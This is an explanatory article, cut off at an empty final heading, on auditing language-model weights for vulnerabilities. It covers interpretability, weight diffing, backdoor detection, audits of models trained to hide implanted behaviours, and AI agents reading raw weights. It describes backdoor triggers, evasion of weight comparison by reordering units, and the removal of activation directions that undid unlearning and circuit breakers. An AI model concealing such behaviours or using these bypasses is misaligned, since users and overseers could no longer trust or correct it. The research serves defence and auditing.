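# Can model weights be audited for vulnerabilities the way source code is?

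## What a source-code audit does, and what model weights offer instead

In a source-code audit, reviewers search a program's text for flaws that an attacker could exploit, preferably before the program's release. They can do this because programmers wrote the text for other programmers to read, and because decades of work have gone into tools that help. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist of a small amount of ordinary code and an enormous table of numbers called weights. A training process, rather than a programmer, set the weights by gradually adjusting them until the model produced the kind of text its developer wanted.

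A model's weights determine how it behaves, including when someone tries to trick it, so a developer who wants to find weak points before attackers do has good reason to examine the weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the weights compute. Whether its tools can do for weights what an auditor does for code depends on what the auditor does, and reading the code is only part of the job.

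### The stages of a code audit

*Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) describes eleven techniques that NIST, the US standards institute, recommends as a minimum. All of them require something to check the program against, such as a specification, a security policy or a list of common weaknesses. The auditor then considers who might attack the program and through which inputs. This often identifies a few small pieces of code, typically under 100 lines each, that a person should read slowly with a specific question in mind, such as whether the program requires authorization everywhere it should.

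The next step is static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. The tool can cover a very large program every night, and its warnings may include the file, the line and even the execution path that leads to the problem. Some warnings are false alarms, and the analysis usually doesn't show whether a weakness is exploitable in practice. But static analysis can catch flaws that testing almost never will. The standard example is a password written into the code, since a tester who doesn't know the password has no reason to type it.

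A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes or other gross misbehaviour. Only a tiny fraction of inputs cause any, so the better fuzzers measure coverage, recording which parts of the code have run, and alter their inputs to reach the rest. Black and colleagues recommend tests that execute at least 80% of a program's statements, but warn that even very high coverage "guarantees little". For example, a test may run the code that follows an "if" but never try the case where the condition is false. Coverage is more useful for finding statements that no test has run, so that somebody can write tests for them.

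When the fuzzer finds a flaw, it saves the input that triggered it so that programmers can reproduce the flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists what the company records for each flaw its Claude models find in other people's software: the exact version of the code, the location, a technical description, the steps to reproduce the fault, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that demonstrates it. One published entry places a memory error in the encryption library wolfSSL at line 733 of the file sha.c. A programmer can change that line and keep the input that triggered the error as a regression test, which every later version has to pass.

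### Finding has outrun fixing

By late 2026 AI models were doing much of the searching for vulnerabilities. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in code, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The best-known effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give security researchers its strongest models to find and fix flaws in widely used software.

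According to the running totals on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws as of 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, more than half of those without outside review, and it knew of 629 patches. The public ledger of individual findings lists fewer fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity adds that total findings grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

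On either count, most of the reported flaws were still open, though Garrity is a persistent critic of the project and patches always lag behind reports. The bottleneck is the people who have to confirm each report and then repair the code. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, reviewed 34 of the reports he had received and judged that 19 described no vulnerability. Handing the repairs to AI doesn't yet solve the problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and broke nothing else. Few patches qualified, and many closed only some of the routes.

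Delay in fixing flaws is riskier than it used to be. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 before the company publishes a serious flaw, on the grounds that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Auditors of weights face the same time pressure with less information, because their findings don't come with a line number as findings in source code do.

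### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, thousands of numbers long in a large model. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer a component called attention brings in information from the lists of other tokens, and a second component, the feed-forward network, processes each list by itself. Neither of them replaces the list. They add to it:

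list after the layer = list before the layer + attention's output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Everything one layer passes to the next goes through it, so researchers usually take measurements there. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and starts again.

The weights are the multipliers in all these steps, and they stay the same whatever the input. The activations are the intermediate numbers, including the residual stream, that the model computes while processing a particular input. A programmer might compare the weights to the program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs.

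Neither is readable as it stands. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the difficulty. Early researchers hoped that each neuron, an individual unit of the network, would represent one concept. A few did, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The explanation is superposition, in which a model can express more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using every neuron for many concepts. Each concept is then represented by a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, which is a particular pattern across many numbers.

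The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding features. It is a small second network, and researchers train it to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here each *d* is a direction the SAE has learned, each *f* is how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant offset. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing *x* accurately and for keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Keeping them at zero matters because a person can inspect a sum of five directions but not one of five thousand. To name a feature, researchers (or, increasingly, another AI model) look at the texts on which it is active. Amodei mentions a feature for "genres of music that express discontent".

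He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. If he is right, that is at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

### The same audit, tried on weights

The first problem in auditing model weights is finding a reference to check them against. A developer can write down how a model ought to behave, but the description will be in ordinary language, which no tool can compare with billions of numbers. Code auditors often lack a full specification too, but they can look for events that are wrong in any program, such as a crash or a read past the end of a buffer. Models have few such events. A successful attack on a model produces fluent text, and the same paragraph of chemistry may be fine for one user and dangerous for another, so a person or another model has to judge every output.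 Black and colleagues list neural-network code among the kinds of software that need specialized testing, which they left out of their scope.

An auditor can't read weights the way they read lines of code, each of which does one definite thing. A single weight takes part in nearly everything the model does, and its value means nothing on its own. The nearest equivalents to readable lines are the features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but an SAE describes activations, which exist only once the model is given an input. Looking at active features is therefore closer to watching a program in a debugger than to static analysis. If the auditor never supplies the input that triggers the bad behaviour, the feature that would reveal it may never become active. Static analysis can find a hardcoded password that nobody would think to type, but that advantage doesn't automatically carry over to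 model weights.

Statement coverage is useless for auditing an ordinary model, because the first prompt passes through every layer and uses nearly all of the weights. Since 2017 software engineers have tried neuron coverage instead, which in its simplest form is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated above a chosen threshold. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven measures of this kind on five language models. Inputs altered to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs altered with noise, so most of the gain came from the inputs being new and hardly any from their causing errors. In most configurations, the measures did track how varied a set of tests was. The models came from older families such as BERT and GPT-2, so the 0.32% figure may not hold for current ones.

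An earlier study, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), seems to point the other way. It reports that neuron coverage differs markedly between normal prompts and attacks, and proposes using the difference to detect attacks as they happen. Both results can be true, because neuron coverage can help detect attacks without showing how much of the model's behaviour remains untested, which is what an auditor uses coverage for in source code.

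Software testers also check their work by planting small errors in a program to see whether the tests catch them. This method does transfer to models. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to work out what it was. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Without a measure of coverage, planting flaws is about the best way to test an audit, though it can't show how many natural flaws the audit misses.

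Reproducing a finding is less of a problem. An auditor can save the prompt, a copy of the weights and the settings, and anyone else with all three can repeat the test. Because a model's output is usually partly random, the result may be a success rate rather than the yes or no a code auditor would get. The record also has no entry for location, because nothing in a model corresponds to line 733 of sha.c.

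Without a location for the flaw, engineers cannot make a local patch. The usual remedy for bad behaviour is more training, which shifts many weights at once and may change behaviour that nobody meant to touch. Researchers can also turn a single feature up or down, which is closer to editing a line of code, but the effects can still spread widely. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, using an extreme setting chosen for demonstration, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Code patches can fail too, as the ones Mierczuk and colleagues examined show. But they judged a patch by whether it closed every known route to the flaw, and an engineer can trace those routes through a program's code. In a language model, the routes to a bad answer include every way of phrasing the request.

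This also weakens the regression test. A developer can still keep every successful attack and retry it on each new version, but a pass shows only that the old wording no longer works.

### Scanning the file is a separate job

Some commercial products scan models, but they answer only part of the question. Certain model file formats can carry program instructions along with the weights. In announcing its own research on backdoored models, Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in these files from behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights. Ordinary malware scanning is the first line of defence against malicious code, but the trained behaviour involves no such code.

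ModelAudit is an example of the first sort of tool. Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* describes it as a static scanner that covers more than 40 file formats and never loads or runs the model. Its main target is pickle, a Python format for saving data that can execute commands when someone opens the file. The security company JFrog found roughly 100 models with such payloads on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Many scanners work from a list of forbidden functions, so an attacker can get past them with a dangerous function that the list omits. ModelAudit starts from a list of permitted functions instead. Safetensors, a safer format, cannot hold executable code, but Chhabria reports that about 45% of popular models on Hugging Face still use pickle.

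This is a code audit in the full sense. The rule is clear (a file of numbers shouldn't run commands), each finding has a position in the file, and switching format removes the problem. Chhabria reports no false alarms in a final run over 100 real models. That is a vendor's figure, but it is believable for a question this well defined. A model that passes is safe to open, but it may still have been trained to misbehave.

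### Three kinds of vulnerability

Here, a vulnerability is a behaviour that someone can trigger on purpose and that the developer or user would not want. Three kinds matter for an audit of weights, and an auditor has to look for quite different things in each case.

Jailbreaks are inputs that make a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The weakness they exploit is an unintended result of training, and every model so far has had some version of it, so an auditor has no model without the weakness to compare a suspect model against. The auditor does at least know which outputs would count as a failure.

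A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which may be a word, a string of characters or some other condition. Microsoft likens it to a conditional instruction that the model has learned to follow when it sees a particular phrase. The closest equivalent in ordinary software is a hardcoded password. Testing is poor at finding either, because the software or model behaves normally on almost every other input. The auditor may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour, but planting a backdoor changes the model, which can leave traces, and the original version may be available for comparison.

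The third kind is the hidden behaviour, an unwanted tendency that a model acquires in training. It appears in use, but the model's answers don't reveal it when someone asks. There may be no trigger to recover and no attacker behind it, although an outsider who learns of the tendency can create the circumstances that bring it out. Asking the model is a weak test, which Amodei compares to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

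### The hope and the doubt

Amodei's boldest claim for looking inside models concerns jailbreaks. He wrote that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model, and that people can currently find each one only by trying it. If developers could see inside, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks" and also to establish what dangerous knowledge a model holds. He doesn't explain how. The most plausible mechanism is that attacks vary endlessly in wording but have to pass through a limited number of internal states, such as the one that represents the dangerous knowledge or the one that determines whether the model refuses. Developers could then guard those states, and an audit of weights could do something no amount of prompting can. But the auditor would still have to find attacks one at a time if they each work through different internal states.

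He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would "bet strongly" on having a diagnostic scan that works reliably on even very advanced models within five to ten years.

Sceptics reply that interpretability has rarely beaten simpler methods on the same practical task. These include testing the model with prompts, reading the reasoning it writes out, and training a small classifier on its activations, which requires labelled examples but no theory of what the activations mean. Some interpretability researchers share this doubt. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their team at Google DeepMind has given up ambitious reverse-engineering and now picks concrete problems and measures its progress on them. The team had earlier published negative results for sparse autoencoders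 (SAEs) on practical tasks.

Anthropic's own team has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had long focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms inside models, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. With 2027 less than a month away, this change is hard to reconcile with the original timetable. Lindsey's reasons differ from the sceptics'. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 does so much more than its predecessors. Lindsey expects that methods relying on a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as a result. These are among the simpler methods that interpretability has so far struggled to beat.

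## Comparing the weights with a base model

Programmers who review a change to a program usually read the diff, a listing of the lines added or removed. An auditor can often start on a model in the same way. Most people who publish a language model made it by fine-tuning an existing one, called the base model, which means training it a little further on their own data. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one model, Llama 2 7B. If the base model is public, the auditor can subtract its weights from those of the new version and study only what changed.

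### Subtracting the weights

A model stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each matrix multiplies a list of activations *a* to produce another list. For each one the auditor computes

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

For the same input, the output of the fine-tuned matrix then differs from the base matrix's output by exactly ΔW·*a*.

Sometimes the subtraction is unnecessary because the changes are already shared as a diff. A popular method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is ΔW. People share the two matrices as a small file, called an adapter, which other users add to their own copy of the base model.

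It isn't yet a readable one, because fine-tuning nudges a great many weights by small amounts. The standard tool for finding structure in such a table is the singular value decomposition, or SVD, which rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = UΣVᵀ = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* is a direction in the matrix's input, each *u* is a direction in its output, and each σ (a singular value) is a strength. When the input points along *v*₁, the change adds a vector to the output that points along *u*₁ and is σ₁ times as long as the input. The *v*'s are at right angles to one another, and so are the *u*'s. The pieces come in order of strength, so if the first few σ's are much larger than the rest, the first few pieces describe most of the change.

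Suppose a two-by-two base matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 4), and the fine-tuned matrix has rows (5, 3) and (−1, 1). Then ΔW has rows (3, 2) and (−2, −3), and no single entry stands out. But ΔW maps the input (1, 1) to (3 + 2, −2 − 3) = (5, −5), which is five times as long as the input. It maps (1, −1) to (3 − 2, −2 + 3) = (1, 1), which is the same length as the input. The two inputs are at right angles and so are the two outputs, so these are the singular directions, with σ₁ = 5 and σ₂ = 1. The first piece has rows (2.5, 2.5) and (−2.5, −2.5), and the second has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). They add up to ΔW, and the first accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the sum of its squared entries. The main change from fine-tuning is therefore that an input along (1, 1) now adds a multiple of (1, −1) to the output.

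Zhong and Raghunathan give a reason to expect new behaviour in the strongest pieces. When training corrects a matrix on one example, the correction is

−η*g**a*ᵀ

where *a* is the matrix's input, *g* is the slope of the error with respect to its output, and η is the step size. That is a single piece of the kind SVD finds. If training repeats the same input for many steps, the *g*'s add up but *a* stays the same, so the total is still a single piece. A backdoor comes close to this case. Every poisoned example contains the same trigger and calls for the same sort of response, so the corrections pile up in one place, while corrections from varied, ordinary examples point in many directions. This is an intuition rather than a proof. In real training each layer's input shifts as the earlier layers change, and nothing guarantees that one behaviour ends up in one piece.

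### A monitor built from the difference

Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor from this idea. Each layer has two matrices that write into the residual stream, one in attention and one in the feed-forward network. For each matrix, they took the difference from the base model and kept the 20 strongest output directions of that difference. While the model runs, the monitor measures how closely each token's activations align with each direction. It records the highest and lowest values that ordinary conversations produce and flags any conversation with a value outside that range.

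The false-positive rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. For one direction, the chance that the *n*th ordinary conversation sets a new high or low is 2/*n*, so for *t* directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%, and the measured rates were lower.

The main test used models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The monitor stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 1.2%, but the results depended a good deal on how the backdoor was inserted.

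| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, five kinds of trigger | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| All weights, three kinds of trigger (averages) | 56–99% | about 1% |
| Poisoned human feedback, five models (average) | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The rate was 100% for four of the five adapters. Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that the fifth did worse because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary chats. They retrained it with rarer words, and the monitor caught more attacks before the model began to answer, but the rate by the end of the answer was still only 70%. Rates for fully fine-tuned models varied widely around their averages. When the backdoor needed two trigger words together, the rate ranged from 17% to 100% among checkpoints saved after the model had learned the backdoor.

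A simpler check, which measured only how far the activations had moved from the base model's and not in which direction, caught 97% of attacks on one of the models with poisoned feedback and 12% on another. Those models had also learned to refuse harmful requests during the same training, and in some of them this moved the activations further than the backdoor did. Measuring separate directions makes it possible to distinguish the two changes, which a single distance can't do.

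The same monitor also detects questions about subjects a developer has trained a model to forget. It flagged 91% of these questions for a model that had "unlearned" Harry Potter, 36% for one that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking, and 95.42% for one trained with "circuit breakers", a method that scrambles the model's activations when harmful content comes up.

Zhong and Raghunathan then removed the flagged directions from the activations as the model ran. Unlearning had lowered the second model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 64% to 31%, and removing the directions raised it back to 56%. On the model with circuit breakers, the same intervention combined with a short prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests to 82%, compared with 9.6% for the best of three other attacks. Comparing the weights therefore exposed what an auditor would call a finding, a serious weakness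 in the safety training, without anyone searching through prompts. However, only someone who holds the weights can exploit it.

### What turned up in ordinary models

An auditor can use the monitor by running a large set of conversations through a model and reading the ones that produce the most extreme values along some direction. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations on three widely used open models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For all three, many of the conversations this picked out contained jailbreak attempts, probably because safety training was part of what had changed from the base model. For OLMo, and to a lesser degree Qwen, a surprising number were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Other topics included marketing strategy for OLMo and Llama, equation solving for Llama, and Chinese political ideology for Qwen.

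Some of these findings have stronger evidence than others. The word "Midjourney" appears in 1.6% of OLMo's extreme conversations but only 0.1% of its fine-tuning data. That data is public, and the researchers traced the requests to ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had shared. The evidence about Qwen's ideology is weaker, because the Chinese word for socialism appeared in 15 of Qwen's extreme conversations, compared with 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's.

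None of these methods finds a backdoor until someone enters its trigger. On a running service, the monitor can raise an alarm at the first attack, but in an audit before release, the testers have to supply the trigger themselves.

### Reading the difference as words

To close that gap, the auditor has to get something readable from ΔW itself. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates each of the same output directions into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. If fine-tuning has given the model a habit of talking about whales, "whale" should be near the top of at least one list.

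The simplest translation, the logit lens, multiplies a direction by the matrix that the model uses after its last layer to score possible next tokens. This treats the layers in between as if they did nothing. The J-lens includes them:

token scores = W_U · J · *u*

Here *u* is the direction, W_U is that final scoring matrix, and J is an estimate of what the remaining layers do to a small change, averaged over ordinary text. A refinement called the J++-lens reduces the noise in J.

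Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They used five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, which gave six models. For each, they made a second version trained to behave like the base model whenever the trigger was absent. They applied the J++-lens to the weight difference without using the trigger, and a word naming the backdoor appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings.

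On the plain versions, comparing only the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method, so an auditor gained little from examining the weights. The weights mattered more on the second versions, in which training had removed the backdoor's trace on ordinary text. Output and activation comparisons depend on that trace and mostly failed, while the weight comparison was hardly affected. Reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour the same, hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the output and activation comparisons. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so a careful auditor would run at least two.

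The score of 11 out of 12 also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it measures where a known word lands in the list. A real auditor wouldn't know the word and would have to decide which of many odd tokens is a sign of a backdoor. The study's controls show how easy it is to get this wrong. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, designed to find the trigger, ranked it just as high in these harmless models. It had found what fine-tuning taught the model to notice, so an auditor would still have to run the model on each candidate to see whether it causes harmful behavior.

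In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) aim to describe weight differences in sentences instead of word lists. They made 4,760 small weight differences, each of which makes a model bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of them to train an adapter that makes a modified model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the 100 they had held back, the answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale of accuracy. The same models scored 1.21 without the adapter, and guesses based on their replies to 20 varied questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the secret code was of a kind not used in its training. But an adapter trained for hidden topics was useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and the reverse was also true. An auditor who doesn't know what sort of flaw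 to expect therefore wouldn't know which adapter to build.

### Screening adapters in bulk

A site that hosts thousands of adapters can't have someone study each one, so it needs a check that takes little compute, like the malware scan that already runs on uploaded files. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, which never runs the model. For each of four attention matrices in one late layer, it computes five numbers from the adapter's weight change, ΔW, including the largest singular value and its share of the total. A simple statistical classifier then uses these 20 numbers to judge whether the adapter has a backdoor. The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule, so the weight change it produces should be concentrated in fewer directions than the change from honest training.

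For each of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the team trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all of them correctly. The classifier detects more than a person could read off the weights. When only 1% of an adapter's training data was poisoned, the planted word almost never appeared among the top 20 tokens of the strongest direction.

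Even with no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, the true false-positive rate could be around 6%, which would mean hundreds of false alarms on a site with 10,000 adapters. The poisoned adapters in the test also used the same two kinds of trigger as those in training, and the attacker in the study didn't know about the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could try to spread the change over more directions, and they leave open how well the detector would work in that case.

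CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage check designed to catch backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so its account is weaker evidence than a test on adapters that someone else had poisoned.

### Keeping only the strongest piece

Asking a model about a hidden behaviour doesn't reveal it. To get around this, Naphade, Ramanathan, Ryd and colleagues (2026) tried SVD rank truncation in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. They kept only the strongest component of each ΔW, added it back to the base model, and asked the resulting model about its behaviour. In the worked example, this would mean keeping only the component with rows (2.5, 2.5) and (−2.5, −2.5).

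The strongest piece stays the same strength, so any exaggeration in the behaviour comes from losing whatever restrained it. The researchers guess that the strongest piece carries the implanted behaviour and the weaker ones carry the later training to conceal it. There is no strong theoretical reason why training should separate the two so neatly, and nobody has confirmed that it does.

The test models come from *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours that they have learned not to disclose. One of them gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. When asked about its quirks, the full model gave a bland answer about hedging on controversial topics, while the truncated model described itself as overly agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations. In the full experiment, each truncated model answered 15 such questions, and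 a second AI model read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

The success rate was 85 to 98% for models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents describing it. For models that had learned it from conversation transcripts demonstrating it, the rate was only 18 to 38%, no better than prompting the unmodified model.

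The most likely reason for the gap is that the document-trained models were better at describing their own habits even before any training in concealment. At that stage they confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the transcript-trained models. Truncation can at best undo the concealment, so it can't make a model confess a habit it never learned to describe. The shape of the differences may also matter, since most of each ΔW was in one strong component in the document-trained models and was more spread out in the transcript-trained ones.

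These models were also an easy case, since each had only one thing to hide. When the researchers tried truncation on a model with 52 small biases learned from a faulty reward system, the strongest piece alone revealed none of them. Keeping three pieces revealed three biases and led the guesser to name the reward system as their source. An auditor doesn't know in advance how many pieces to keep, but can try several settings with little extra work. Naphade and colleagues report that a black-box method, which exaggerates the differences between two models' output probabilities, matches truncation on this benchmark.

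### Watching a trait grow during training

Developers have an advantage over outside auditors because they can compare a model with its earlier checkpoints at any point in training. Zhong and Raghunathan cite earlier work in which adding or subtracting the difference between two models' weights strengthened or weakened the abilities that fine-tuning had affected. Weight arithmetic is a way to look for a particular trait using this effect.

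The developer fine-tunes two copies of a model, one on examples of the trait and one on examples of its opposite, and subtracts the second set of weights from the first:

*w* = θ₊ − θ₋

Here θ is a single list of all the model's weights. Anything the two copies share, such as the format of the examples, mostly cancels. During the real training run, the developer computes the cosine similarity between *w* and the change in weights so far, τ = θ_now − θ_start. A rising value suggests that training is pushing the model towards the trait.

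Researchers tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. With a few exceptions, similarity to an "evil" direction identified the models trained on such data. The researchers didn't need to find an input that made a model misbehave, and static analysis has the same advantage over testing.

But the developer has to name the trait first, so the method only searches for known kinds of problems. Its output is a single number, which doesn't indicate where or when the trait will appear. The method also depends on examples of bad behaviour that people could recognise and write down, so it might miss a subtler form of the same trait.

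### What the comparison depends on

All of these methods require the auditor to know which base model the suspect model came from, have the base model's weights, and trust that model. Publishers usually declare a base model, but the declaration can be wrong. The auditor can roughly check it by measuring how much the two models' weights differ, since a genuine fine-tune normally stays close to its base. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the same measurement would expose someone who had shuffled a model's internal units to defeat the comparison.

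Even with the right base, the difference can be hard to use. Fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot changes thousands of behaviours at once, so a backdoor may be far from the strongest piece of the difference. Developers often merge fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, which causes a similar problem. In a merger of four, a change present in only one model is reduced to a quarter of its strength, while changes common to all four keep their full strength. Quantisation, which rounds weights to save memory, adds a small error to almost every entry. Where fine-tuning moved the weights by less than a rounding step, ΔW is mostly rounding error. An auditor of a merged or quantised model should ask for the files from before that step.

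The most serious limit is that subtraction cancels out anything the two models share, including any backdoor already in the base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume a harmless base throughout. Ordinary jailbreaks present much the same problem, because comparing a chatbot with its raw base model shows what safety training added, not which requests it failed to cover. A code diff also leaves out unchanged code, but a reviewer who distrusts that code can open the file and read it.

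When no trusted base exists, the auditor can look for another reference model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the activations of models with different architectures, so any trusted model could in principle serve, although the paper presents its findings as leads that need checking by other means. Auditing without a reference is less reliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, their monitor caught every attack on two of the five models with poisoned feedback, but on another it caught 7% of attacks and flagged nearly 10% of ordinary conversations.

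## Using AI agents to read the weights

Until late 2026, nobody could read a file of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Then Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could work out what a small neural network was for from its raw numbers. They also had the model repair networks and write new ones from scratch, and they call all of this weight-space programming.

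For an auditor, reading the weights matters most. If this worked on large language models, the auditor could give a file of weights to an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools) and ask what was wrong with it. The auditor wouldn't need a trusted base model or have to guess which prompts to try.

### Naming a game from its weights

In the simplest experiment, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text, with no tools and no way to run the network. It answered that the game was Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and gave its confidence as 99%. It was right about that network and three others, and also named the shapes that three small image-generating networks had learned to draw.

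A person could have done the same, according to Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. The network takes in a ten-by-ten grid in five channels, one for each kind of content, and the prompt labelled the channels "agent", "moving objects" and so on. Each first-layer weight therefore belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. Every square in every channel has 32 weights leading out of it, and their overall size is

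size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

Goedecke computed this in three lines of Python and plotted the result as a heatmap. Breakout's paddle appears as a horizontal line at the bottom, and Pac-Man's corridors as a maze.

A team at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, spent three days checking the MIT results. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026), explains where the pictures come from. If a kind of object never appears on a square, training never adjusts the weights for that object on that square, so they keep their small starting values. The heatmap is therefore close to a record of where objects appeared during training. The first layer has 100 squares × 5 channels × 32 units = 16,000 weights, or 93% of the network's total.

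Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in all 12 of their runs. Both fell to chance when the team shuffled the numbers within each matrix, so their answers came from the weights. This ability is recent. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5, released in July 2026, got 28 of 29 right.

To test how much Astra could work out from the weights, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In one, Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by standing on it and choosing "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes in their three-by-three grid and named the game in all three runs. When an earlier network had learned to use only six of the holes, Astra found exactly those six. But it reported that the player collected moles by stepping on them and that "do nothing" was an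 action to avoid. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly, but it missed that the ship was firing and called the game Frogger in all three runs.

Astra recovered where things are but mostly missed what the actions do, which is what an audit is mainly about. The one exception was a game in which "up" and "down" fire shots instead of moving the player. In one of three runs, Astra inferred that because the player never leaves the middle row, the strong "up" and "down" weights must be for something other than movement, and it guessed shooting with 64% confidence.

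An AI agent reading weights can fill gaps in the evidence with what it remembers about familiar datasets. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without labels for the outputs. The model did the arithmetic well. It worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps, and that the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, which doesn't affect the network's abilities. Opus 5.5 still found the two groups in their new places, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photographs, and labelled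 as "frog" an output whose strongest feature responded mostly to trees.

An agent's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. On shuffled game networks, which contain no game to identify, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%.

### Networks that a model wrote itself

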